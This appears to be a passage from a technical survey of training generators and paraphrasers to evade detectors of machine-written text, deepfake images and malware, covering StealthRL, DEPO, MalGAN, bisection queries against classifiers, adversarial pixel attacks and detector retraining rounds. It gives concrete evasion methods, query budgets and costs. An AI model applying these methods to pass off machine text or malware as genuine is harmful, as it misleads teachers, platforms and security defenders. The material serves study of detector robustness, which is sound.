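| Generator trained against | Perplexity | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original Llama-2) | 8.7 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.0 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
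| RoBERTa-base | 8.9 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-probability | 9.0 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Log-rank | 9.7 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DetectGPT | 9.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DetectLLM | 9.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Every detector did worse against the generator trained on its scores. This training also greatly weakened detectors that work similarly, but often did not weaken others. Training against RoBERTa-large did not affect DetectGPT's performance, and training against DetectGPT made the text slightly easier for RoBERTa-large to catch. If the generator had learned to write like a person, every detector's AUROC would have moved towards 0.5.

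Nicks and colleagues also noticed that the detectors that were hardest to beat made the best training targets. Training against the log-probability detector cut its AUROC to 0.32 but left the median AUROC across all six detectors at 0.74. Training against the log-rank detector cut its AUROC only to 0.61 but lowered the median to 0.60. They suggest that a strong detector relies on features that other accurate detectors share. They saw this pattern in only a handful of generators, and they excluded DetectGPT as an outlier.

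Results against four commercial detectors were mixed. Training lowered the AUROC of Originality.ai from 0.99 to 0.62 but barely changed Sapling's, which went from 0.75 to 0.74. GPTZero and Winston AI were already close to chance on these short continuations before training, at 0.57 and 0.53, so there was little detection left to evade.

The AUROC can also understate how much training weakens a detector. In a test modelled on creative-writing homework, Nicks and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, against Originality.ai. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85. But a school needs a low false-positive rate to avoid accusing many innocent pupils. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the share of machine-written stories the detector caught fell from 89% to 32%. A second round of training cut this to 23%.

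Longer samples did not help detection much after the generator was trained. Doubling the length from about 120 tokens raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the untrained generator's text, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the trained generator's text. Training also worked without examples of the exact task. After a chat model was trained on general instructions and ChatGPT's answers to them, ranked by RoBERTa-large, that detector's AUROC on the model's essays fell from 0.83 to 0.43.

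About 10,000 queries, enough for 5,000 pairs, gave useful evasion of RoBERTa-large. That many queries to the commercial detectors typically cost less than $150.

Training against a detector made the text slightly worse. Human raters compared 182 pairs of passages, one from the original Llama-2 and one from the version trained against Originality.ai, and preferred the original in 61% of judgments. When GPT-4 judged versions trained against RoBERTa-large, it slightly preferred the trained model when the penalty was moderate and the original when the penalty was weak.

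With a very weak penalty, the text became incoherent, as the three-output example predicts. One generator trained against GPTZero began an abstract with "Neuroimaging evidence suggests that" and went on to British Army battalions at Singapore and Zener cards, which are used in tests of telepathy. Its perplexity was 29.8, and the detector's AUROC was 0.06. With stronger penalties, the text stayed coherent, and the AUROCs in the same table are 0.14 and 0.16. Those two values are hard to reconcile with the paper's transfer results, where GPTZero's AUROC is 0.57 for a generator with the same perplexity as one of the two trained with stronger penalties.

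### Two paraphrasers from 2026

Later work trains a separate paraphraser to rewrite finished text, so the rewrite can be checked against the original for changes in meaning. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, February 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 machine-written texts, using the group comparison described above with eight rewrites per text. The reward combined the scores of two open detectors, RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT (a faster relative of DetectGPT), with a measure of similarity in meaning that had a tenth of the weight. Although the detectors' parameters are public, the training algorithm used only their scores.

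Two other detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, were not used in training. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, and MAGE is a trained classifier. The right-hand columns show how much machine-written text each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human text.

| Detector | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Caught, before | Caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (used in training) | 0.806 | 0.691 | 20.3% | 0.2% |
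| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 0.661 | 0.089 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars (held out) | 0.705 | 0.055 | 36.7% | 0.2% |
| MAGE (held out) | 0.983 | 0.891 | 84.3% | 8.9% |

After the attack, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055, which means it ranked the rewritten text as *more* human than real human text almost every time. Ranganath and Ramesh describe Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as close to random chance, but chance would be an AUROC of 0.5. The Binoculars scores still strongly separated rewritten text from human text, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector uses to flag machine text.

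StealthRL's rewrites lost much of the original meaning, although the similarity measure used in the reward stayed at 0.90 out of 1. They scored 0.32 on a separate test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases by the untrained model. A language model that rated the writing on a five-point scale gave StealthRL 2.5 and the ordinary paraphrases 3.8. The reward measured meaning only through the similarity measure, so the paraphraser could lose meaning in ways that didn't lower that score.

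*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DEPO. The paraphraser maximises its score, less a KL penalty, while keeping its average BERTScore at or above 0.85. This constraint replaces the usual approach of adding meaning to the reward with a fixed weight. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, taking context into account. In the paper's tests, it was more sensitive than a whole-sentence measure to small edits that change the meaning, such as swapping who beat whom.

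To enforce the floor, the training algorithm adds the two advantages of each rewrite, one for evasion and one for BERTScore, and multiplies the second by a weight $\lambda$. After each step it updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t - \eta(\mu - 0.85)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average BERTScore of the latest rewrites and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\mu$ drops to 0.80, $\lambda$ rises and meaning counts for more in the next step. If $\mu$ climbs to 0.90, $\lambda$ falls and evasion takes over again.

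Wang and colleagues trained the paraphraser on 1,000 machine-written texts against MAGE, the detector that had best resisted StealthRL. They then measured how many texts passed as human-written.

| Detector | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (used in training) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| RoBERTa-large | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
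| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

The effect on MAGE is clearly due to training, because ordinary paraphrasing had little effect on it. The held-out rows are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because Binoculars already passed 47% of the untouched text and 74% after paraphrasing without detector feedback. When Wang and colleagues trained another paraphraser against RADAR, on different texts, 95% of its output passed RADAR but only 19% passed MAGE.

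DEPO's rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.857. A language-model judge rated them 4.94 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, compared with 4.96 for ordinary paraphrases and 2.94 for StealthRL's rewrites. No human raters checked these scores. One published example is about a rower whom Snoop Dogg wrongly congratulated on an Olympic gold medal. StealthRL's rewrite kept the first sentence but dropped the entire incident. DEPO's rewrite kept the incident but left out that the post had gone viral.

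The BERTScore floor largely determined how far evasion could go. MAGE gave DEPO's rewrites an average "human" score of 0.87 with a floor of 0.80, 0.71 with a floor of 0.85, and 0.02 with a floor of 0.90. So this paraphraser needed room to change the wording, and a forger who must reproduce a text almost word for word has little such room. The results don't rule out evasion by faithful rewriting, because a floor of 0.90 also excludes much harmless rewording. Ordinary paraphrases, which the judge found almost perfectly faithful, have a BERTScore of only 0.854.

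### When the detector answers only yes or no

A verdict is a score that is either 1 for a pass or 0 for a rejection. If the detector rejects every output in a group, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing about evasion from that group. With a pass rate of 1%, a group of 8 has only a 7.7% chance of containing a pass.

Preference pairs have the same weakness. Nicks and colleagues point out that a forger would have to discard every pair in which both texts got the same verdict. At a pass rate of $p$, the share of usable pairs is $2p(1-p)$, or about 2% when $p$ is 1%. Collecting 5,000 usable pairs would then take about 500,000 queries rather than 10,000. Hiding the score also hurts honest users, such as a teacher who needs to know how confident the detector is before deciding whether to accuse a pupil.

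Training can speed up after a slow start as more samples pass. Once training raises the pass rate from 1% to 5%, 34% of groups of 8 contain a pass, and at a pass rate of 20%, 83% do. Only a pass rate of zero makes this method impossible, as with the perfect discriminator that gives every fake exactly 0.

### Finding the boundary by bisection

A forger can also choose which images to submit. Suppose the forger blends an image that fails half and half with a real photograph that passes. If the blend passes, the verdict changes somewhere between the blend and the failing image; if it fails, the verdict changes somewhere between the blend and the photograph. Testing the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten queries locate a point where the verdict changes to within a thousandth of the distance between the two original images, and twenty queries to within a millionth.

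The share of the photograph that a fake needs in order to pass serves as a kind of score, even if the detector gives only verdicts. A fake that passes with 20% of the photograph mixed in is nearer to passing, along the line between the two images, than one that needs 60%. A forger could use this share to rank fakes even when the detector rejects all of them. The ranking takes several queries per fake and may mislead if the verdict flips more than once along the line. It also works badly for text, because words can't be blended the way pixel values can.

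Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries this approach takes against a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each measured feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags, one that it passes, and an ideal message that would sell the most. Each departure from the ideal carries a penalty, and the spammer tries to find the message with the lowest penalty that still passes.

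Suppose the filter flags a message when $2a + b > 10$, and the spammer knows what $a$ and $b$ measure but not the formula. The method has four steps.

1. Start from the flagged message and change its features, one at a time, to those of the passing message until the verdict flips. This takes at most one query per feature. Say it flips on $a$.
2. Bisect on $a$ to reach the boundary, for instance at $a = 3$, $b = 4$.
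3. Lower $a$ by 1, then raise $b$ until the message is back at the boundary. This happens at $b = 6$, so one unit of $a$ counts as much as two of $b$. With more features, repeat the search for each.
4. Return to the ideal message, say $a = 6$, $b = 4$. Lowering $a$ by 3 gets it through, while $b$ would have to fall by 6. If both changes cost the same per unit, change $a$.

Lowd and Meek prove that when features vary continuously and each change carries a penalty proportional to its size, the spammer can get as close as desired to the passing message with the smallest total penalty. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier.

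Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the polynomial result to classifiers for which either the flagged or the passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) adds that the forger can evade the classifier without reconstructing it. Neural detectors usually have neither a linear boundary nor a convex region, so these guarantees don't cover them. The theorems are also about finding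 one good item, whereas a generator has to learn a rule that works for new ones.

### Surrogate detectors

A forger can also use the detector's answers to build a surrogate detector and then train against the surrogate's gradient, as Meng and colleagues did with two commercial text detectors. Hu and Tan (2017) used this idea much earlier against malware detectors, in a system called MalGAN, which they described in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*.

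Their detectors judged a program by a list of 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. MalGAN's generator takes the list for a piece of malware and adds calls to it. It never removes any, because that might break the program, so the design meets premise 3's requirement that the output stay useful. In each round, the target detector gives verdicts on the new lists and on a batch of harmless programs. The surrogate, a small neural network, learns to reproduce those verdicts, and the generator then trains on the surrogate's gradient. To let the gradient through, the generator outputs values between 0 and 1 during training instead of yes-or-no choices, much as GradEscape later averaged over words.

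Hu and Tan tested six kinds of target detector, including decision trees and random forests, which classify through chains of yes-or-no questions and have no useful gradient. The targets detected between 91% and 96% of unmodified test malware. After MalGAN's training, they detected at most 0.2% of the malware it modified when MalGAN and the target had learned from the same programs, and at most 2.1% when they had learned from different programs.

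The experiment assumes that the forger knows which features the detector uses, which helps the forger a good deal. Hu and Tan argue that a forger could find out by renaming the functions that a harmless program calls and watching whether the verdict changes. This is easier with a detector that reads a list of function calls than with a neural network that reads raw pixels. The approach remains in use, and *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) trains a surrogate on a black-box detector's verdicts to obtain a gradient.

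MalGAN's surrogate keeps training as the generator changes, as a GAN discriminator does, but it learns from the target's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, instead of the true origin of each item. The target never changes, so the generator moves towards whatever the target passes, whether or not it resembles harmless software.

A surrogate can have a usable slope even if the target detector rejects every fake, because the real items in the training data still pass. But the forger already knows which items are real and which are generated, so the detector's verdicts on them add information only where they are wrong. If the detector makes no mistakes on these items, the queries were wasted, and the surrogate is an ordinary GAN discriminator that the forger could have trained without access to the detector.

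## What a fixed detector fails to constrain

With a usable gradient or enough queries, a forger can train a generator to score higher on a fixed detector. Under Premise 3, this training can produce outputs that pass and still serve their purpose. But the score measures only whether an output passes, so nothing in the objective keeps outputs useful, varied or similar to real content.

### The average score is linear

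Write $q(x)$ for the probability that the generator produces output $x$, and $D(x)$ for the fixed detector's score. Training raises the average score:

$$S(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,D(x)$$

The detector never changes, so $D(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, and $S$ is linear in $q$. A generator that samples from each of two distributions half the time gets exactly the average of their scores, so variety alone doesn't raise the score.

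Let $D_{\max}$ be the highest score of any output the generator can make. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$D_{\max} - S(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,\big(D_{\max} - D(x)\big)$$

No term on the right is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when $q$ gives no probability to outputs that score below $D_{\max}$. Any distribution over only the top-scoring outputs is therefore optimal, including one that always produces the same top-scoring output. The distribution of real content doesn't appear in the formula.

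Take a generator that can draw only four images:

| Image | Share of real images | Share of the original generator's images | Fixed detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Neutral face | 45% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Frowning face | 15% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Striped pattern | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |

The detector's scores for the three faces are optimal against the original generator. For the striped pattern, the formula for the optimal score gives 0/0, because neither the real data nor that generator ever produces it. Its score of 0.95 is just the value that the detector's training happened to produce.

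The original generator's images score 0.42 on average. A generator that reproduced the real shares exactly would average 0.58, one that drew only smiling faces 0.80, and one that drew only stripes 0.95. So if a generator imitated real faces perfectly, further training against this detector would make the imitation worse. If the generator can't draw stripes, it scores highest by drawing the same smiling face every time. If the detector also gave neutral faces 0.80, any mixture of smiling and neutral faces would score equally well.

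A different loss doesn't change this. The averages of $-\log D$ and of the raw score are also linear in $q$, and both rank the outputs in the same order as the score.

In a GAN, retraining the discriminator prevents the generator from settling on one output. If 40% of real faces smiled and the generator drew only smiling faces, the best retrained discriminator would lower their score to 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, and raise the score of neutral and frowning faces to 1. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that the best generator for any fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the point with the highest score. They conclude that every generator update in an ordinary GAN is a partial collapse towards that point, and that the discriminator's next update counteracts the collapse.

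Metz and colleagues showed this with training data that formed eight clusters in a circle. An ordinary GAN's generator moved from cluster to cluster and never put much probability on more than one at a time. They then *unrolled* the discriminator, which means that before each generator update, the algorithm simulated the discriminator's next ten updates and took its reaction into account. The generator then quickly spread over all eight clusters. In a harder test with 1,000 kinds of image and a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, unrolling raised the average number of kinds the generator produced from 31 to 327. Unrolling would not help with a fixed detector, because a fixed detector has no updates to simulate.

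Real training may stop well short of total collapse. A gradient step moves each output toward a higher score from its current position, so outputs that start in different places can end at different local maxima. Training from scores alone reinforces only outputs that are sampled, so it never reinforces an output with zero probability.

How much collapse matters depends on the forger's purpose. A forger who wants one video of one politician loses nothing if the generator can make only that video, but collapse makes the generator nearly useless to a forger who needs ten thousand different profile photographs.

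### Why the highest scores are often blind spots

The striped pattern in the example lies in a *blind spot*, a region of possible outputs that a detector classifies as real although they are not like real content. A detector is trained on real items and the output of some known generators. Almost all possible images resemble neither, so their scores depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

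An ordinary accuracy test rarely reveals a detector's blind spots. If one in a million of a generator's outputs falls into a blind spot, a test on 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding none. Training the generator, however, searches for outputs that score highly, and an output can score highly because it is realistic or because the detector is wrong. The more outputs the search covers, the more likely it is that the highest score comes from an error.

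Carlini and Farid's *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) showed how close such errors can be to ordinary fakes. Their main target was a neural network trained to tell real photographs from images made by one generator, ProGAN, but it could also recognise the output of ten others. Its AUROC was about 0.97 on their test images, and still 0.94 after the images were blurred or JPEG-compressed. They attacked it with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err.

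| Change to the fake images | Access to the detector's parameters | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of 40% of the pixels | Yes | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Lowest bit of every pixel | Yes | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch, the same on every image | Yes | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One setting of the generator's input | Yes | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Tiny pixel changes computed on a surrogate detector | No | 0.96 | 0.22 |

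Flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel's brightness by one level out of 256, which nobody can see. Half of the fakes passed as real after this change to 1% of their pixels. To attack the detector without access to it, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller surrogate detector on ProGAN images and never queried the target. The surrogate was clearly worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85, but the images that fooled it usually fooled the target too.

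Fooling the detector took only about a tenth of the change needed to fool a neural network trained to recognise everyday objects. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes over 2,000 images, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the training data contained a compression artefact, which would mean the detector had partly learned how the files were saved.

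These experiments altered finished images or a generator's input, but none trained a generator. The fourth attack, which used StyleGAN, comes closest to training. StyleGAN takes one input for broad attributes such as pose and another for details such as freckles. A single setting of the second input made most of its faces pass the detector, and they looked as realistic as before. An unmodified generator could therefore produce useful images that the detector missed. For a forger, this is the best case of premise 3, because the fake keeps all its value without becoming any more like a photograph. The detectors are from 2020, so the numbers are out of date, but the distinction between passing and resembling real content doesn't depend on them.

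### An earlier case from steganography

People who hide messages in images faced the same problem before GANs existed. *Steganography* means hiding a message in an innocent-looking file, and *steganalysis* means detecting such messages. A simple method, LSB matching, raises or lowers selected pixel values by one so that their last bits encode the message. Detectors find these messages by measuring statistical features that the changes disturb.

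Pevný, Filler and Bas (2010) turned the detectors' features into an objective in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. Their algorithm, HUGO, hides a message while minimising a weighted sum of the changes in an extended set of the features that detectors already used, and it can handle more than ten million features. On a standard image collection, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching at the same level of security.

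In 2011, Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub detected HUGO using features that its model had left out. As a simple example of how this can happen, suppose an algorithm preserves only the count of each brightness value in a row of six pixels. It can then turn 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 into 5, 9, 5, 9, 5, 9. A detector that counts values finds no difference, but one that compares neighbouring pixels finds five jumps where there was one. HUGO's model was far richer but still incomplete. When an objective is built from a detector's features, optimisation can damage any property that those features miss.

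### SHADE: passing by writing more simply

In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez encountered a textual version of this in September 2026. They entered a competition for generating text that evades detectors the entrants can't see. Their system, SHADE, fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 using the group comparison described earlier. The reward is one surrogate detector's "human" score minus a KL penalty, with no term for meaning or fluency. The surrogate is modelled on a leading entry from a 2025 detection competition.

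The surrogate had an F1 score of 99% on its own validation data. F1 combines the share of machine texts that are caught with the share of flagged texts that are in fact machine-written. SHADE writes up to ten candidates per prompt and stops at the first one that the surrogate rates as clearly human. With this procedure, 65 of 66 texts passed after training, compared with one for the original model. With a single try per prompt, 39 passed (59%).

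| | Original Llama | Trained, KL weight 0.05 | Trained, KL weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that passed the surrogate | 1.5% | 98.5% | 80.3% |
| Average length in words | 551 | 374 | 434 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Rate of repeated word pairs | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 | 52.1 |

The best evader wrote shorter texts with a smaller vocabulary. The vocabulary result is stronger than it looks, because a shorter text normally repeats itself less. Dividing average words by average sentences gives 27 words per sentence, up from 25, so the simplification lies mainly in the choice of words. Repetition alone doesn't explain the evasion, since the model with the heavier penalty repeated itself more but evaded the detector less often.

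Tommasel and Rodriguez also tracked how varied the model's choices of the next word were during training. Under the lighter penalty, variety fell sharply after about five passes through the data, at the same time as the texts became shorter. Under the heavier penalty, it stayed higher. When they removed the penalty and let training change all the parameters, the model produced repeated tokens, an extreme case of the nonsense that a weak KL penalty allows. As the linearity argument predicts, variety decreased as the penalty weakened.

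SHADE finished sixth against the competition's unseen detectors, and a variant that trained only a small set of added parameters finished seventh, both in the middle of the rankings. Tommasel and Rodriguez suggest that the generator had learned patterns that exploit their particular surrogate detector.

### RealGen: detectors as a reward for realism

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite outcome for images in *RealGen*, which uses a very similar method. They wanted to remove the "overly smooth skin" and oily sheen that make many generated portraits look artificial. In their system, a language model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed one, and FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, draws the picture. They first fine-tuned both models on examples, mainly from a set of real images with captions. Then they trained each model in turn while keeping the other frozen, starting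 with the language model.

For each image in a batch, the reward adds up three numbers, after rescaling each so that none dominates:

- the "real" score of Forensic-Chat, a detector that looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin and malformed hands;
- the "real" score of OmniAID, a detector of less visible traces such as abnormal noise;
- a text-alignment score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt.

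Both parts train under a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning on this kind of generator often scores images after only a few drawing steps, when they are still noisy and blurred, and detectors that weren't trained on such images score them inaccurately. Ye and colleagues therefore designed RealGen to finish each image before scoring it.

The test used 1,000 prompts, each matched to a real photograph. The first four rows show average "real" scores out of 100, and the last row shows how often GPT-5 picked the generated image as more realistic than a real one.

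| Judge | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen, prompts unchanged | RealGen, prompts expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (used in training) | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID (used in training) | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort (held out) | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 with instructions (held out) | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| Preferred to a real photograph | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |

The gains on the held-out judges are decent evidence that RealGen learned more than its two detectors' quirks. That evidence is weaker than the five rows suggest, because the last two are based on the same model and Effort still rated the images as more likely fake than real. All five scores also come from judging images singly or in pairs. A generator that produced the same convincing face for every portrait prompt would do just as well, so the table can't rule out collapse.

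Part of the improvement came from the prompts. The language model learned to write prompts that requested "flaws and imperfections" and ended with phrases such as "shot on iPhone". These changes raise the score by making the picture look more like an everyday photograph, whereas a flipped bit raises it without visibly changing the picture.

### Which added terms account for the difference?

RealGen's objective has a text-alignment term and a second detector, which SHADE's lacks, and both objectives have a KL penalty. RealGen tested replacing the detectors with other rewards and measured what each training stage contributes, but these tests don't separate the effects of the three terms. Rewards based on human preferences raised the share of wins over real photographs to only 19% and 23%, compared with 43% for the detector reward. So if all the runs began from the same fine-tuned model, the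 choice of reward mattered a great deal.

**Text alignment** keeps the output useful, since it would count against a striped pattern when the prompt asks for a face. It can't explain the realism, because an obviously synthetic face can match its prompt perfectly. Alignment scores ranged only from 86.2 to 86.8 across the untrained generator and the three trained with different rewards. Results from the paraphrasers DEPO and StealthRL also suggest that adding a term for meaning to the objective helps preserve meaning but constrains little else.

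**A second detector** reduces the share of outputs that escape detection. If one output in a thousand fools the first detector and one in a thousand fools the second, only one in a million fools both, provided their errors are independent. They may not be. In Carlini and Farid's surrogate experiment, two detectors trained on similar data made the same mistakes. RealGen uses two detectors that check for different things, which should help, but its reward adds their scores, so a very high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. StealthRL also trained a model against two detectors, and the model did not learn to write like a person.

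Neither term removes the linearity. A sum of fixed scores is another fixed score, with its own favourite outputs.

**The KL penalty** does remove it, and in an ideal case it does much more. Let $p_0$ be the original generator's distribution, and suppose the detector is optimal against that generator, so that its raw score is $\log(p_{\text{real}}/p_0)$. With the raw score as the reward and a penalty weight of 1, the objective becomes

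$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{real}})$$

This reaches its maximum of zero only when the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. In the four-image example, the scores 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25 correspond to odds of 4, 1 and 1/3. Multiplying the generator's original shares of 10%, 45% and 45% by these odds gives the real shares of 40%, 45% and 15%. The striped pattern's share stays at zero whatever its score, because the original generator never produced it. So a fixed detector *can* train a generator to imitate real content.

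The conditions are strict. The weight must be 1, because at 0.5 training squares the odds and overshoots to 76% smiling faces, 21% neutral and 2% frowning. The original generator must already be able to produce everything real, and the detector must be optimal against that generator. SHADE's surrogate had instead learned from a 2025 competition's texts, many steps removed from Llama 3.2's own output. Both projects also rewarded the detector's probability instead of its raw score.

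Both projects used a KL penalty, so its presence can't explain the difference, although its strength might. The difference more likely comes from what the detectors measured. Forensic-Chat detects flaws that a person can see, and the original generator's images had many of them, so the generator could easily raise its score by removing greasy skin. Forensic-Chat is partly a detector of a property, the kind that can train a generator to have the property it tests for. SHADE's surrogate apparently responded to length and vocabulary, which a generator can change without writing any more like a person.

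The two projects also trained against their detectors to very different extents. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained until nearly every text could pass within ten tries. Ye and colleagues trained for about 230 steps, and OmniAID still scored the resulting images at only 47 out of 100 on average. According to the linearity argument, a weaker penalty and much longer training would make RealGen drift towards a narrow set of images too, whether or not they looked real.

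## Retrained detectors and detectors the generator never saw

A defender who notices fakes getting through can collect some and train a new detector, and premise 4 then fails. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) tested a single round of this in *What makes fake images detectable?* Their detector classified small patches of a face image separately and averaged the results. They continued training a finished ProGAN generator against both this detector, which stayed fixed, and a discriminator, which kept learning and kept the images realistic.

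The images hardly changed, but the detector's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. Its average precision, which, like the AUROC, measures ranking without a threshold, fell less. So some of the fakes that passed probably still scored below real photographs, and a stricter threshold would have caught them without any retraining.

Chai and colleagues then trained a second detector on the tuned generator's images, and accuracy recovered. They also recorded which part of each face image contained the most predictive patch. The first detector had relied mainly on hair and background, while the second relied less on the background and more on facial features. This suggests that a generator can easily correct a plain background but has more trouble with textures such as hair.

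The forger could of course tune the generator against the second detector too, so one round doesn't show who wins in the long run.

### Five rounds with StyleGAN2

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, continued the contest for five rounds, using StyleGAN2 and a collection of face photographs. In round 1, they trained a pool of generators in the ordinary way, each from a different random start, and then trained detectors on images from 15 of them. In each later round, they trained new generators from scratch. These had to fool their own discriminators and also one frozen detector from every earlier round, by minimising

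$$-\log D(x) - \phi \sum_j \log C_j(x)$$

where $x$ is a generated image, $D$ is the discriminator's score, $C_j$ is the score from the detector of round $j$, and $\phi$ sets how much the detectors count. A weight of 0.001 was enough, and the generators learned to fool the detectors early in their training. Pathak and Dufour then trained new detectors on the new generators' images, and the next round began.

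The table shows the share of generated images that each detector caught. The test was strict because the images came from ten generators that the detector had not trained on, and the generators had trained against copies of the earlier detectors other than the ones tested.

| Detector trained on images from | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images | Round 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
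| Round 1 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 2 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 3 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 4 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 5 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| *FID of the images* | 37.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.8 |

Every detector also correctly classified at least 95% of real photographs. The diagonal shows how well retraining works, and the figures to its right show how badly each existing detector does against later generators. The round 4 detector caught 1.8% of round 5 images and was no harder to fool than the round 1 detector.

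The bottom row gives the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, a standard measure of image quality. It is calculated by comparing the averages and spread of the features that an image-recognition network computes from real and generated images. Lower is better, and 0 means that the averages and spread are the same for both sets. The FID stayed near 37 throughout, so evading the detectors made the images neither better nor worse, and the generators had replaced one set of telltale flaws with another.

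Pathak and Dufour were surprised that the generators within a round all developed much the same new flaws, despite having been trained independently. A detector trained on 15 of them recognised images from the other ten, which it would not have done if each generator had developed different flaws. They suggest that StyleGAN2 generators are all more prone to some flaws than others, so if training rules out one set, they all develop the next most likely set.

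Detection of current images fell from 99.6% in round 2 to 85.8% in round 5. Pathak and Dufour think the generators may be starting to differ from each other, which would make unfamiliar ones harder to recognise. The images may instead have fewer detectable flaws. Testing each detector on new images from the generators it had trained on would help distinguish these explanations, but the table covers only unfamiliar generators. The round 5 result also varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and five rounds are too few to show where the decline ends.

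### Retrained detectors miss the old fakes

The first column of the table shows the problem with simply replacing the old detector with the new one. The round 2 detectors caught none of the round 1 images, and a forger could make such images with an unmodified StyleGAN2.

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) offers an explanation for why detectors miss fakes from generators they never saw. A network trained on real images and one family of fakes can easily learn to recognize only the low-level artifacts of that family. It then classifies any image without those artifacts as real, including other kinds of fakes. The paper instead classifies images using features from a network not trained to separate real from fake, and reports significantly better results on unfamiliar generators.

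A simpler remedy is to keep all the old detectors and flag an image if any of them flags it, but false alarms add up. If each of five detectors wrongly flags 5% of real photographs and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 23%. The defender could instead train a single new detector on both old and new fakes. The published table doesn't cover either option.

In a variant of the experiment, Pathak and Dufour required the generators to fool only the previous round's detector. The generators did so, but the detector from two rounds before easily caught their output because they had gone back to the earlier flaws. From then on, they alternated between two sets of flaws. A defender who has kept the previous detector can therefore catch a forger who trains only against the latest one.

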